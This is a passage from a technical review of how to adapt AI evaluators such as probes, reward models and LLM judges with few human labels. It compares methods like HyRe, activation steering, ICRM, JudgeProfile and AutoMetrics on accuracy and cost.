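Xie and colleagues then used these evaluators as rewards. They fitted a new probe to 500 answers that GPT-4o had labelled, using 50 of them to choose its settings. Each evaluator trained its own copy of the same 4-billion-parameter language model on 1,600 science prompts. GPT-4o scored the results on 100 other prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

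| Evaluator that gave the reward | Final score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained language model) | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| Probe on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| Probe on Qwen3-1.7B | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| Probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| Written verdicts from Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 1.7B probe scored 0.643 and the 8B judge scored 0.594, but their intervals overlap considerably. The 1.7B probe was also the best of four probes, which average 0.575, slightly below the judge. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe of any size would do as well. Each model's score comes from a single training run, and another run could change the order.

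The 8B probe did worst of the trained evaluators even though it had agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed answers. In the groups of answers that Xie and colleagues inspected, it gave almost every answer a reward above 0.95, so the language model had little to learn from. This shows that a head on a frozen model can have a problem similar to that of overconfident judges.

The probe had another advantage because it learned to predict labels from GPT-4o, which also graded the final answers. The 8B judge had no such labels, so the experiment compares an evaluator adapted on 500 answers with one that wasn't adapted. In a blind check, people preferred the probe-trained model's answer to the untrained model's on 72 of 100 prompts. This suggests that the improvement was real, but the check didn't include the model trained with the 8B judge.

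The probe's performance on other tasks is uncertain. A probe trained only on science questions reached a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical labels, so some of what it learned carried over to a related field. Dialogue, writing and personal taste are further from science, and Xie and colleagues caution that new domains may need new labels.

### What each costs to run

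The difference in time is more convincing than the difference in quality. By the time Xie and colleagues compared the trained models, the 1.7B probe had used 2.33 hours of cumulative judge time and the 8B judge 24.98 hours, 10.7 times as much. Some of this saving comes from the probe's smaller language model, since the judge has 4.7 times as many parameters. The rest comes from other differences, including that the judge has to generate a verdict for every criterion.

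Total training time fell much less, from 11 hours 12 minutes to 8 hours 52 minutes, because many of the judge's calls ran at the same time and the language model still had to write its answers and update its parameters. The probe's labels were also cheap, at about $2.43 for all 500 answers, but only because GPT-4o supplied them, and human labels would cost far more.

Comparing answers in pairs widens the gap in computation. In the RRC experiments, the language model wrote eight answers to each prompt. Comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 64 verdicts, and taking eight votes on each comparison raises that to 512. A reward model would need eight scores. Comparing the eight answers with each other would take 28 comparisons before repeat votes, so anchors save computation only for larger groups.

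Judges can also fail to give a usable verdict. Xie and colleagues tested Rubric-RM, a trained judge that compares answers in pairs, on their science questions. Their program could read only 40% of the 8B version's outputs. What appears to be the same judge scored 82.7 on RewardBench in the STEP-GRM comparison, so the new format probably caused the failures. A reward model avoids this problem because it always returns a number, though the number can still be wrong.

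For a small evaluation, the difference in speed may not matter. The 8B judge took about 1.3 seconds per criterion, so checking 200 answers against eight criteria each would take about 34 minutes, even if it handled them one at a time. The probe would take about two minutes. Someone who wants to rank a few hundred answers once can choose whichever evaluator agrees better with the target labels, but someone training a language model has to multiply the evaluation time by thousands of steps.

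## What can one to ten labels do?

Ten labelled pairs are too few to train a new head or determine 19 separate weights, but they can help to choose between existing evaluators. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyRe, a method that gives a reward model 100 slightly different heads and uses a few labels to find out which of them suit a new task. The obvious alternative is to put the same labels in a judge's prompt as examples.

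### How HyRe works

The 100 heads share one language model and learn from the same UltraFeedback preference pairs. Without another source of variation, they would end up nearly identical, and changing their weights would have almost no effect. To keep them different, each head's score is the sum of the outputs of two small networks, one that is trained and one whose random parameters never change.

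Suppose training pushes the score gap between two answers towards 2. If one head's random network gives a gap of 0.5, its trained network must add 1.5. If another head's random network gives −1, its trained network must add 3. Both heads reach 2 on this pair, but their trained networks have learned different functions, so the heads may disagree about a pair unlike any in the training data.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which uses many heads of this kind in a later reward model, warns that the heads are too similar if the random networks have too little weight. With too much weight, the random networks can outweigh what the heads have learned.

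To adapt the model, HyRe runs every head on the target labels and counts its mistakes. If head k makes eₖ mistakes, its weight is

wₖ = exp(−eₖ) / (exp(−e₁) + exp(−e₂) + … + exp(−e₁₀₀))

If there were only three heads, and they made 0, 1 and 3 mistakes, the exponentials would be 1, 0.37 and 0.05, and the weights about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The score of a new answer is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. Nothing needs retraining, and the extra heads and weights add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

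Lee and colleagues describe this as a form of Bayesian updating. All heads start equally credible, and each mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. A single label therefore changes little. If 70 of the 100 heads get it right, their share of the total weight rises from 70% to 86%. With more labels, the gap between better and worse heads grows quickly. Suppose one head is right 80% of the time and another 60%. After five labels, they will typically have made one and two mistakes respectively, so the better head has 2.7 times the weight. After 50 labels, with ten and twenty mistakes, it has about 22,000 times the weight.

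Counting mistakes also limits the damage from a wrong label. Lee and colleagues also tried the Bradley–Terry loss, which has no upper limit. With that loss, a head that gave the labelled winner a probability of 0.1% would lose almost all its weight over that one pair, even if the label were wrong. With ten labels, the Bradley–Terry version scored 62.3% on one safety test, compared with 71.3% for counting mistakes. With a single label, it scored slightly higher, at 62.5% compared with 60.8%.

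HyRe's heads all learned from the same overall preferences and differ only by chance, so none of them represents a named objective. ArmoRM's correctness head, by contrast, learned from correctness grades. A large weight on HyRe's head 61 doesn't mean that the user cares about honesty or brevity, so nobody can read the weights as a list of priorities or correct one by hand.

### HyRe against a judge with examples

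Lee and colleagues compared HyRe with few-shot prompting on two safety sets from RewardBench. "Donotanswer" contains questions that a language model should decline to answer, and "refusals" contains dangerous or offensive requests. The table gives pairwise accuracy by number of labels.

| | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Donotanswer** | | | | | | | |
| HyRe | 58.6 | 60.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 | – | – | – |
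| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 44.4 | 50.3 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 | 63.4 | 41.2 | 62.6 | – |
| **Refusals** | | | | | | | |
| HyRe | 88.9 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 95.2 | – | – | – |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 79.4 | 82.7 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 72.2 | 44.4 | 79.0 | – |

HyRe outperforms GPT-4o-mini on both sets with the same number of labels, but much of its lead exists before either uses any. With no labels, HyRe leads by 14.2 points on donotanswer and 9.5 on refusals. Ten labels shrink the donotanswer lead to 6.6 points, because the judge gains 20.3 points and HyRe gains 12.7. On refusals, the lead grows because HyRe gains 6.3 points and the judge gains 2.8. The specialized reward model was therefore the better evaluator for these two tasks, but the results don't show that HyRe always learns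 more from each label.

Accuracy also varies a good deal with the labels drawn, which the averages don't show. With ten labels on donotanswer, HyRe's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, about as large as its lead. A user has only one set of ten labels and can't average over several draws.

The size of the model HyRe used here is unclear. The comparison labels it as Llama-3.1-8B, but the 8-billion-parameter reward model in the main experiment scored 93.0 on RewardBench's safety section before any reweighting. The model in this comparison started at 58.6 and 88.9 on two parts of that section, which is hard to reconcile with 93.0 and closer to what the 2-billion-parameter models achieved.

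Both sets mostly test one rule, which is to prefer the answer that declines. GPT-4o-mini did worse than guessing on donotanswer until it saw examples, perhaps because it favoured the more informative answer. A one-sentence instruction might have fixed that without any labels, but the comparison varies only the number of examples.

Adding examples doesn't reliably improve a judge. Llama-3.1-8B fell below 50% on both sets with 20 examples and recovered with 40, which looks more like a prompt problem than a change in what the model had learned. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* reports similarly mixed results with eight examples, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall RewardBench accuracy from 72.0% to 74.6% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's from 57.9% to 50.7%.

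Examples may be more useful if they include reasons. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave four language models one to eight examples of an annotator's choices and asked them to predict that annotator's other choices. The best combination beat the same kind of judge without examples by 9.9 percentage points, and the largest gains came from examples that included the annotator's spoken explanation of the choice. Logs of how the annotator moved around the screen often made the predictions worse.

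The 9.9-point gain is the largest across four types of example, four numbers of examples and four models, and He and colleagues drew the examples only once for each annotator and combination. The typical gain is likely to be smaller. Still, it is usually easier to get someone to explain eight choices than to get eighty choices from them, and an LLM judge can use the explanations, whereas HyRe can use only the choices.

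### Testing the headline claim

Lee and colleagues say that HyRe beats the best reward models of its size on RewardBench with only one to five labels per dataset. Their results for three models are more modest:

| | Unmodified model | 100 heads, equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
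| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 |

With one label, the stronger 2B model scored lower than it did unmodified. Five labels brought it to 88.5, only 0.1 points above the unmodified model, a difference too small to be meaningful. Ten labels gave a clearer gain of 1.3 points, but accuracy on the hard chat section fell from 77.2 to 74.7. The weaker 2B model also lost accuracy on that section while improving elsewhere.

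One label was also worse than none when Lee and colleagues used HyRe to choose the best of several summaries. With no labels, equal weights won 61.4% of comparisons. One label lowered this to 60.0%, and eight labels raised it to 63.1%. Choosing more carefully which pair to label is unlikely to help with so few labels. In another test on RewardBench, labelling the pair the heads were most uncertain about gave 84.3% after one label, while labelling a random pair gave 85.3%. Choosing by uncertainty did better only from ten labels onwards.

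The "one to five labels" are per dataset. RewardBench has 27 datasets, so five labels for each makes 135 in total. HyRe fits separate weights for each dataset, whereas the models it is compared with on the leaderboard get no labels and use the same parameters throughout. This setup fairly represents adapting a model to one narrow task, but it makes the leaderboard comparison unequal. A better few-shot baseline would be a multi-objective model with weights refitted using the same labels.

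The generative judges in the comparison are also old, and include Claude 3 Sonnet, an August 2024 version of GPT-4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored between 84.2 and 86.8. None of them received examples. Beating them is therefore weak evidence of how a current judge would compare if given ten labeled examples.

### When none of the heads fits the task

HyRe can only mix the heads it has. On donotanswer, Lee and colleagues used the test answers to find the best possible weights and still reached only 76.5%. HyRe reached 71.3% with ten labels, so most of the remaining errors came from the heads and not from a shortage of labels.

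The limits are clearer when the target differs more from the training data. Lee and colleagues adapted a model to either the helpfulness or the harmlessness labels in an Anthropic dataset. Reweighting for harmlessness raised accuracy on the harmlessness half from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model fully trained on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. One reason for the gap may be that UltraFeedback's grades don't cover harmlessness, so the heads had little chance to learn different ways of scoring it.

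However, the model fully trained for harmlessness scored only 32.1% on helpfulness, while the reweighted model scored 64.2%. HyRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it can't reverse a head's preferences. This makes it less flexible but also reduces the harm a bad set of labels can do.

Outside preference learning, HyRe often had almost no effect. Lee and colleagues tried it on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, for example because the photographs come from new locations. On four of the datasets, covering online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs, reweighting changed the score by at most 0.1 points. On a fifth, made up of tissue images from different hospitals, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 5.3 points.

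Lee and colleagues suspect that reweighting helps when people disagree about what is better and fails when the inputs have changed. This explanation fits the results but is hard to apply in advance. Someone with ten labels from a new task may not know whether the unadapted model makes mistakes because the user has unusual priorities or because it can't assess the new material accurately.

### Steering a judge from the inside

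Few-shot prompting leaves it to the language model to work out what the examples have in common. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, from July 2025, introduces a method that extracts this information from the examples and inserts it directly into the model. It changes the outputs of attention heads, which are internal units that pass information between the tokens of a text and have nothing to do with the output heads of a reward model. The method has three steps:

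- The language model reads each labelled example, and the program records the output of every attention head at the last token. It then averages these outputs over the examples.
- A search by trial and error looks for the attention heads that matter. It tries out random selections for 600 steps and comes to favour those that lead to correct verdicts on labelled examples.
- For a new answer, the program replaces the outputs of the selected attention heads with the stored averages and asks whether the answer meets the criteria. The score is the probability that the model says "Yes".

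The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the examples no longer take up space in the prompt. However, it needs access to the model's internal activations, so it can't be used through an ordinary commercial interface.

Here are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RewardBench:

| Method | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes", no steering | 0 | 50.1 |
| Prompted judge | 0 | 72.0 |
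| Prompted judge | 8 | 74.6 |
| Steered model | 12 | 76.1 |
| Steered model | 40 | 76.0 |
| Steered model | 130 | 77.2 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | 130 | 73.6 |

With twelve examples, the steered model improved by 26 points over its starting point. That starting point was no better than guessing, although the same language model got 72% right when asked to name the better answer, so some of the improvement must come from fixing a poor way of asking. The fairer comparison is with the prompted judge that had eight examples, which the steered model beat by 1.5 points. Twelve examples is slightly more than the one to ten considered here, and the paper doesn't test the steered model with fewer.

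The method looks stronger against specific biases. In one test, the wrong answer was padded to make it longer. The prompted judge chose the correct answer 1.4% of the time without examples and 8.7% with eight, so eight examples were not enough to correct its bias toward longer answers. The steered model chose correctly 78.4% of the time, but it had 80 examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

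### A reward model that reads examples

An ordinary reward model can't use examples in its input. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) placed eight labelled pairs before each answer that two existing reward models scored. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 70.2% to 67.8% for one model and from 68.2% to 65.7% for the other.

ICRM learns to use a few labels because every case in its training comes with between one and sixteen other labelled pairs. It takes the examples, the new prompt and one answer, and returns two numbers without generating any text. The first works like an ordinary reward model's score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability p that people prefer A to B.

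The second number measures how much evidence the model has. Hong and colleagues combine it across the two answers into a total, τ, and treat p as the centre of a range of plausible probabilities. The standard deviation of that range is √(p(1 − p)/(τ + 1)). If p is 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.26 when τ is 2 and 0.06 when τ is 50, whereas an ordinary reward model would report only 0.7 in both cases.

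Training rewards the model for predicting the label but penalizes it for moving away from a starting belief in which every probability is equally likely. The penalty is λ/N, where N is the number of examples and λ is a constant. Hong and colleagues prove that the best value of p for the preferred answer is then

p = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ at 0.1, the value they chose, this is 0.917 for one example and 0.994 for sixteen. The model's predictions should therefore be less certain when it has fewer examples.

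The accuracy figures for small numbers of examples are disappointing:

| Evaluator | Examples | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| ICRM, 4B | 1 | 60.5 |
| ICRM, 4B | 4 | 65.7 |
| ICRM, 4B | 8 | 67.6 |
| ICRM, 4B | 64 | 70.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 0 | 67.7 |
| Single-score reward model, 8B | 0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B as a prompted judge | 0 | 70.3 |

With eight examples, ICRM only matches ArmoRM with none, and it scores below a prompted judge of the same size. It overtakes the judge at 64 examples, by half a point. However, RM-Bench mostly tests which answer is correct or safe, and existing evaluators can already judge that fairly well. ICRM should be more useful when the user's standard is unusual.

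Hong and colleagues tested this by reversing every label in the examples, so that the more harmful or dishonest answer counted as better. ICRM followed the reversed standard more often as the number of examples grew, in up to 89% of cases. A model with fixed scores can't do this. Hong and colleagues point out that someone could use the same flexibility to steer ICRM towards harmful answers.

Another test reversed only some of the labels and counted ICRM as successful if it followed the reversed standard in the same proportion. With eight examples, ICRM missed that proportion by about 10 percentage points on average, which was closer than Qwen3-4B came as a judge with examples. Matching the proportion makes sense if the labels reflect a real division of opinion. But if two of the eight labels are mistakes, a good evaluator should follow the other six.

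One experiment suggests that eight examples can define a training reward for correctness about as well as an ordinary reward model or a program that checks final answers. Hong and colleagues gave ICRM eight pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions and used its scores to train a small language model, which then solved 53.8% of 500 test problems. Training with the ordinary reward model gave 51.4%, and training with the program gave 50.4%. ICRM's lead over the ordinary model is only twelve problems, and a version with a different λ reached 50.2%, so the experiment doesn't show that ICRM is better.

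### Does the model use the labels or only the text?

An evaluator can improve after seeing examples without learning which answers the user preferred, because the prompts alone may reveal the topic or the kind of user. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this with personalized reward models that read a user's earlier choices. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples and left the text unchanged. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, although the labels now described someone with the opposite taste.

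The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised training accuracy from 48% to 97%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues think the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Rewording the prompt didn't help.

ICRM's reversed-label result is much better, but the two tests differ. ICRM had to infer one broad standard, such as harmfulness, from consistent examples, while the personalized models dealt with the choices of individual users. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its simulations, small models that learned from plain preference labels adapted well to familiar kinds of people but badly to a new kind. Adding the time each person took to decide nearly closed the gap, presumably because a quick choice suggests a strong preference.

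The screen logs in *PERSONAJUDGE* included timings and often did harm, so timing data may not help a prompted judge. HyRe avoids the shortcut problem because its weights depend only on whether each head agrees with the labels. The check is easy to repeat for a judge by reversing the labels in the prompt and seeing whether the verdicts change. If they don't, the examples are not conveying the user's preferences, however accurate the judge is.

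### Newer judges

The few-shot comparisons above all use language models from 2024 or 2025. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, tests newer models but gives them no examples. Its judges predicted whether people would prefer answer A, prefer answer B or call it a tie. The best single judge was correct 48.1% of the time in one set of results (Gemini-3.1-Pro) and 50.3% in the other (GPT-5.4), compared with about 33% for random guessing. A majority vote of eight judges did no better than the best single judge, and an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences beat the vote.

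So newer models still have a lot to learn about what people want on an unfamiliar, subjective task. A few examples might teach them much of it, since a stronger model may be better at inferring the rule behind eight choices. But the examples might also help as little as the extra judges did.

A user with ten labels could compare HyRe with a current judge by adapting each on nine labels and testing it on the tenth, holding out a different label each time. That gives only ten test results per evaluator, so unless one fails badly, cost and ease of use are better reasons to choose between them than their scores.

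## What can a few dozen to a few thousand labels do?

A few dozen target labels are enough to start fitting combining weights, and the fit keeps improving noticeably up to one or two hundred labels. With a couple of thousand labels for one task, fine-tuning the whole judge usually works better. In September 2026, *JudgeProfile* compared reweighting with fine-tuning on the same labels, and it provides the best evidence for both points.

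### Fitting weights to a judge's comparisons

In *JudgeProfile*, a generative judge replaces the heads of a multi-objective model. It reads a prompt and two answers and picks the answer that has more of one objective, such as factual accuracy, conciseness or warmth. It does this for 87 objectives in separate calls, then repeats every call with the answers swapped. A comparison counts as +1 if both calls pick answer A, −1 if both pick B, and 0 if they disagree or don't settle on an answer. Logistic regression on the target labels then fits a weight for each objective, as it would for ArmoRM's scores, and a constant that is added to the weighted sum.

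Suppose factual accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and verbosity has a weight of −0.5, and the judge finds answer A both more accurate and more verbose. If nothing else differs and the constant is 0, the sum is 0.4 and A has a 60% chance of being preferred. Unlike ArmoRM's scores, the judge's comparisons show only which answer has more of a quality, so a slightly more accurate answer counts as much as a far more accurate one. People can interpret the weights because each objective has a name, unlike the weights on HyRe's heads.

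The labels came from 17 public sources, including HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and RewardBench. After leaving out ties, the researchers had 35,156 pairs for training and 11,765 for testing. They fitted separate weights for each source and each of 21 judges, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. With all the training labels, mean accuracy rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved on average.

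The gains vary a great deal between sources. These are averages over the 21 judges:

| Source | Unadapted | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (selected pairs) | 65.1 | 94.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62.1 | 78.5 |
| Nectar | 64.5 | 75.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| JudgeBench | 73.2 | 70.9 |

The RM-Bench result is misleading because the researchers used only pairs in which the right answer is plain and the wrong one is elaborate and formatted. A negative weight on length or formatting therefore ranks nearly all of them correctly. Without RM-Bench, the mean gain falls from 5.49 to 3.99 points.

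On JudgeBench, where the task is to find the correct answer, reweighting often made good judges worse. Kimi-K3, the largest judge, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%, while a weak 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 50.6% to 66.9%. The weighted sum includes the 87 comparisons but not the judge's overall verdict, which may contain information the comparisons miss if the judge can solve the problem. There were also only 463 training labels for the 87 weights, so overfitting may have contributed. Adding the overall verdict to the regression seems an obvious remedy, but the fits in the paper don't include it.

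### Where fine-tuning overtakes reweighting

For four of the judges, the researchers also tried LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the 11,765 test pairs. Label counts are per source.

| Method and labels | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
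| Reweighting, 32 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Reweighting, 64 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 70.6 | 68.4 |
| Reweighting, 128 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
| Reweighting, 256 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, all | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |

At 32 labels for each of the 17 sources, the total is 544 labels. Someone with a single task would need only 32, but the results are averages across sources, so the method could do much better or worse on a particular task.

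Even on average, 32 labels do not reliably improve a judge. Two of the four judges did slightly worse with 32 labels than with no adaptation, and one still did with 64. All four improved with 128. In a separate experiment with nine judges and three sources, the gains flattened after 128 to 256 labels.

The 32 labels help even though there are 87 weights to fit. Many of the objectives overlap, such as detail level, depth, breadth and elaboration, so there is less to learn from the labels than the number of weights suggests.

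With 256 labels per source, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. Fine-tuning made two of the judges less accurate. The researchers suggest that a label shows which answer won but not why, so a few hundred labels give little guidance on what fine-tuning should change. Reweighting is easier because the comparisons stay fixed and only their importance has to be learned.

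With all the training labels, a median of 2,131 per source, fine-tuning beat reweighting by 1.4 to 3.5 points on the three Qwen models. For these models, fine-tuning overtakes reweighting between 256 and roughly 2,000 labels per source, but the experiment has no results in between. Fine-tuning can improve the judge's assessment of each answer and apply different priorities to different prompts, whereas reweighting uses one set of weights for the whole source.

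That range is a rough guide at best. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once per label budget, and another run could give a different result. Llama-4-Scout gained only 1.6 points from fine-tuning on everything, possibly because the training settings didn't suit it. Some of the averages also depend heavily on a few large changes. On one summarization source, Qwen3.5-4B agreed with 33.7% of the labels before reweighting and 61.1% after it. A score that far below 50% suggests the judge often called a tie or gave an unreadable verdict, both of which count as errors. That source alone accounts for about 2.3 of the 5.7 points the model gained from full reweighting.

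### Weighting six criteria or writing them into the prompt

A simpler use of the labels is to find which qualities matter and list them as a rubric in the judge's prompt. *JudgeProfile* tests this with the six objectives that had the largest weights for each judge and source. One version puts all six in a rubric and lets the judge weigh them. The other has the judge make a separate comparison for each of the six, then refits the weights on those comparisons.

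| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Rubric with six criteria | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting, six objectives | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Reweighting, 87 objectives | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

Reweighting beat the rubric by 1.8 to 2.8 points on three judges and matched it on Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the four before adaptation. A stronger judge may be better at balancing the criteria on its own, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

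The researchers used all the training labels to choose the six objectives, which gave both versions an advantage that someone with few labels wouldn't have. Choosing objectives with only 32 labels would be much less reliable. However, a person who already knows what they want can write a rubric without any labels, and the results suggest that even a plain list of the right criteria adds one to three points.

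A short list of objectives also requires fewer calls to the judge. Comparing one pair on 87 objectives in both orders takes 174 calls, so 256 labelled pairs take 44,544, and every new pair takes another 174. ArmoRM produces all 19 of its scores in one pass per answer, or two per pair. Cutting the list to six objectives reduces the judge's work to 12 calls per new pair and keeps 70% to 87% of the accuracy gain. Choosing those six still requires comparing the labelled pairs on all 87 objectives first.

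Fine-tuning takes more computation at the start, but afterwards the judge needs only one call per pair. When there are many new pairs to judge, that saving could matter more than a difference of two points.

### Letting a language model propose the objectives

The 87 objectives are general, and a new task may depend on something that isn't among them, such as whether a travel plan leaves enough time between trains. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, have a language model write criteria for the task and then use the labels to weight them. The method has four steps:

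- A language model reads a description of the task and some of the feedback, then produces 17 evaluators. Ten check a single criterion, five use a detailed rubric, one has examples in its prompt, and one has a prompt that a program has tuned.
- A search adds existing measures from a library of 48 and narrows the combined list to the 30 that look most relevant.
- A regression on the labels ranks the 30 and keeps the best five, then a second regression sets their weights.
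- The program writes a report on the chosen measures, with their weights and how closely they track the human ratings.

Some datasets have too few labels to estimate a weight for every measure reliably, and some measures overlap. If "clear" and "easy to follow" get nearly the same scores, ordinary regression may give one a weight of 5 and the other −4, because the labels determine little more than the sum of the two weights. Those weights would produce absurd results on new answers where the two scores differ.

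Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares instead. They first put every measure on the same scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If X is the table of these scores and y the list of human ratings, the method looks for the weights w that maximize

cov(Xw, y)², with w₁² + … + wₖ² = 1

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The solution is simple. Each measure's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. If three measures have correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their weights are about 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. A final step multiplies the weighted sum by one number to bring it onto the scale of the ratings.

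Partial least squares bases each weight only on that measure's correlation with the labels, so it still gives an answer when there are more measures than labels, and it gives similar measures similar weights. But it double-counts measures that overlap. If four of the five chosen measures are about clarity, clarity gets most of the weight. Partial least squares would also be a reasonable way to refit ArmoRM, whose scores are strongly correlated too.

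The table shows how well each method ranked new answers, measured by Kendall's τ against human ratings, with 95% intervals over five runs. The tasks are simplifying sentences (SimpEval), chatbot helpfulness (HelpSteer2), product descriptions (EvalGen), code suggestions (RealHumanEval) and travel planning (CoGym). DnA-Eval uses no labels; a language model chooses three criteria and their weights for each request.

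| | SimpEval | HelpSteer2 | EvalGen | RealHumanEval | CoGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing measure | 0.246 ± 0.00 | 0.327 ± 0.00 | 0.193 ± 0.00 | 0.138 ± 0.00 | 0.074 ± 0.00 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.076 ± 0.08 | 0.039 ± 0.03 | 0.054 ± 0.05 | 0.049 ± 0.06 | 0.223 ± 0.20 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | | | | | |
| Prompted judge | 0.272 ± 0.02 | 0.259 ± 0.01 | 0.161 ± 0.14 | 0.069 ± 0.01 | 0.199 ± 0.13 |
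| DnA-Eval | 0.234 ± 0.03 | 0.255 ± 0.02 | 0.174 ± 0.16 | 0.152 ± 0.01 | 0.185 ± 0.10 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.321 ± 0.04 | 0.324 ± 0.01 | 0.334 ± 0.06 | 0.160 ± 0.00 | −0.034 ± 0.17 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | | | | | |
| Prompted judge | 0.294 ± 0.04 | 0.334 ± 0.02 | 0.272 ± 0.13 | 0.025 ± 0.01 | 0.276 ± 0.19 |
| DnA-Eval | 0.042 ± 0.04 | 0.260 ± 0.02 | 0.232 ± 0.19 | 0.071 ± 0.15 | 0.353 ± 0.25 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.316 ± 0.02 | 0.342 ± 0.01 | 0.382 ± 0.05 | 0.145 ± 0.00 | 0.365 ± 0.08 |

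With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics scored highest on every task, although its leads on HelpSteer2 and CoGym are too small to mean much. Its best result, 0.382 on EvalGen, means it ordered about 69% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. Ryan and colleagues report a largest improvement of 33.4% over a prompted judge, but the table's EvalGen scores, 0.382 and 0.272, give an improvement of 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini, the method ranked CoGym's travel plans no better than chance, while the prompted judge reached 0.199 without using any labels. CoGym has only 72 travel plans, 37 of which were used for training. With 30 candidate measures and 37 labels, some measures will match the ratings by luck. On separate development data with Qwen3-32B, the newly written criteria alone scored 0.433 on CoGym, and adding the library lowered the score to 0.329. The library's measures were not designed for travel plans,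 so they mostly added more chances to match the ratings by luck.

Ryan and colleagues therefore leave out the library by default when there are fewer than 80 labels. They also varied the number of labels from 5 to 640 on the larger datasets and found that performance levelled off at about 80. That is fewer than the 128 to 256 in *JudgeProfile*, probably because their method has only five final weights to set. The tasks and measures of success also differ, so the exact number is only a rough guide.

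The prompted judges in this comparison got the instructions written for the human annotators, but no labelled examples. The results therefore show that fitting weights to 80 labels can improve on a judge prompted without any, but not whether it works better than using those labels for few-shot prompting.

A further experiment used the fitted measures to improve an AI agent. On τ-bench, a test in which agents use software tools to help simulated customers, the agent tried 25 airline tasks eight times each, and each of the 200 attempts was labeled a success or a failure. Using these labels, AutoMetrics selected five measures and dropped two whose weights were negative. An optimizer then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its score on the remaining three. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the optimizer used the true success labels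 directly. The four-point difference is one task out of 25, so the measures appear to have worked about as well as the true labels.

However, the weights are fitted to a particular language model. Ryan and colleagues found that measures built with one model did worse when another model ran them. Replacing the judge with a newer version will probably mean refitting the weights, so the labels are worth keeping.

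### Correcting the scores of an existing judge

All of these methods break the verdict into separate qualities, but with 20 or 40 labels, correcting the judge's overall score may be enough. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bridge, a method that does this with only a few parameters and no access to the judge's internals.

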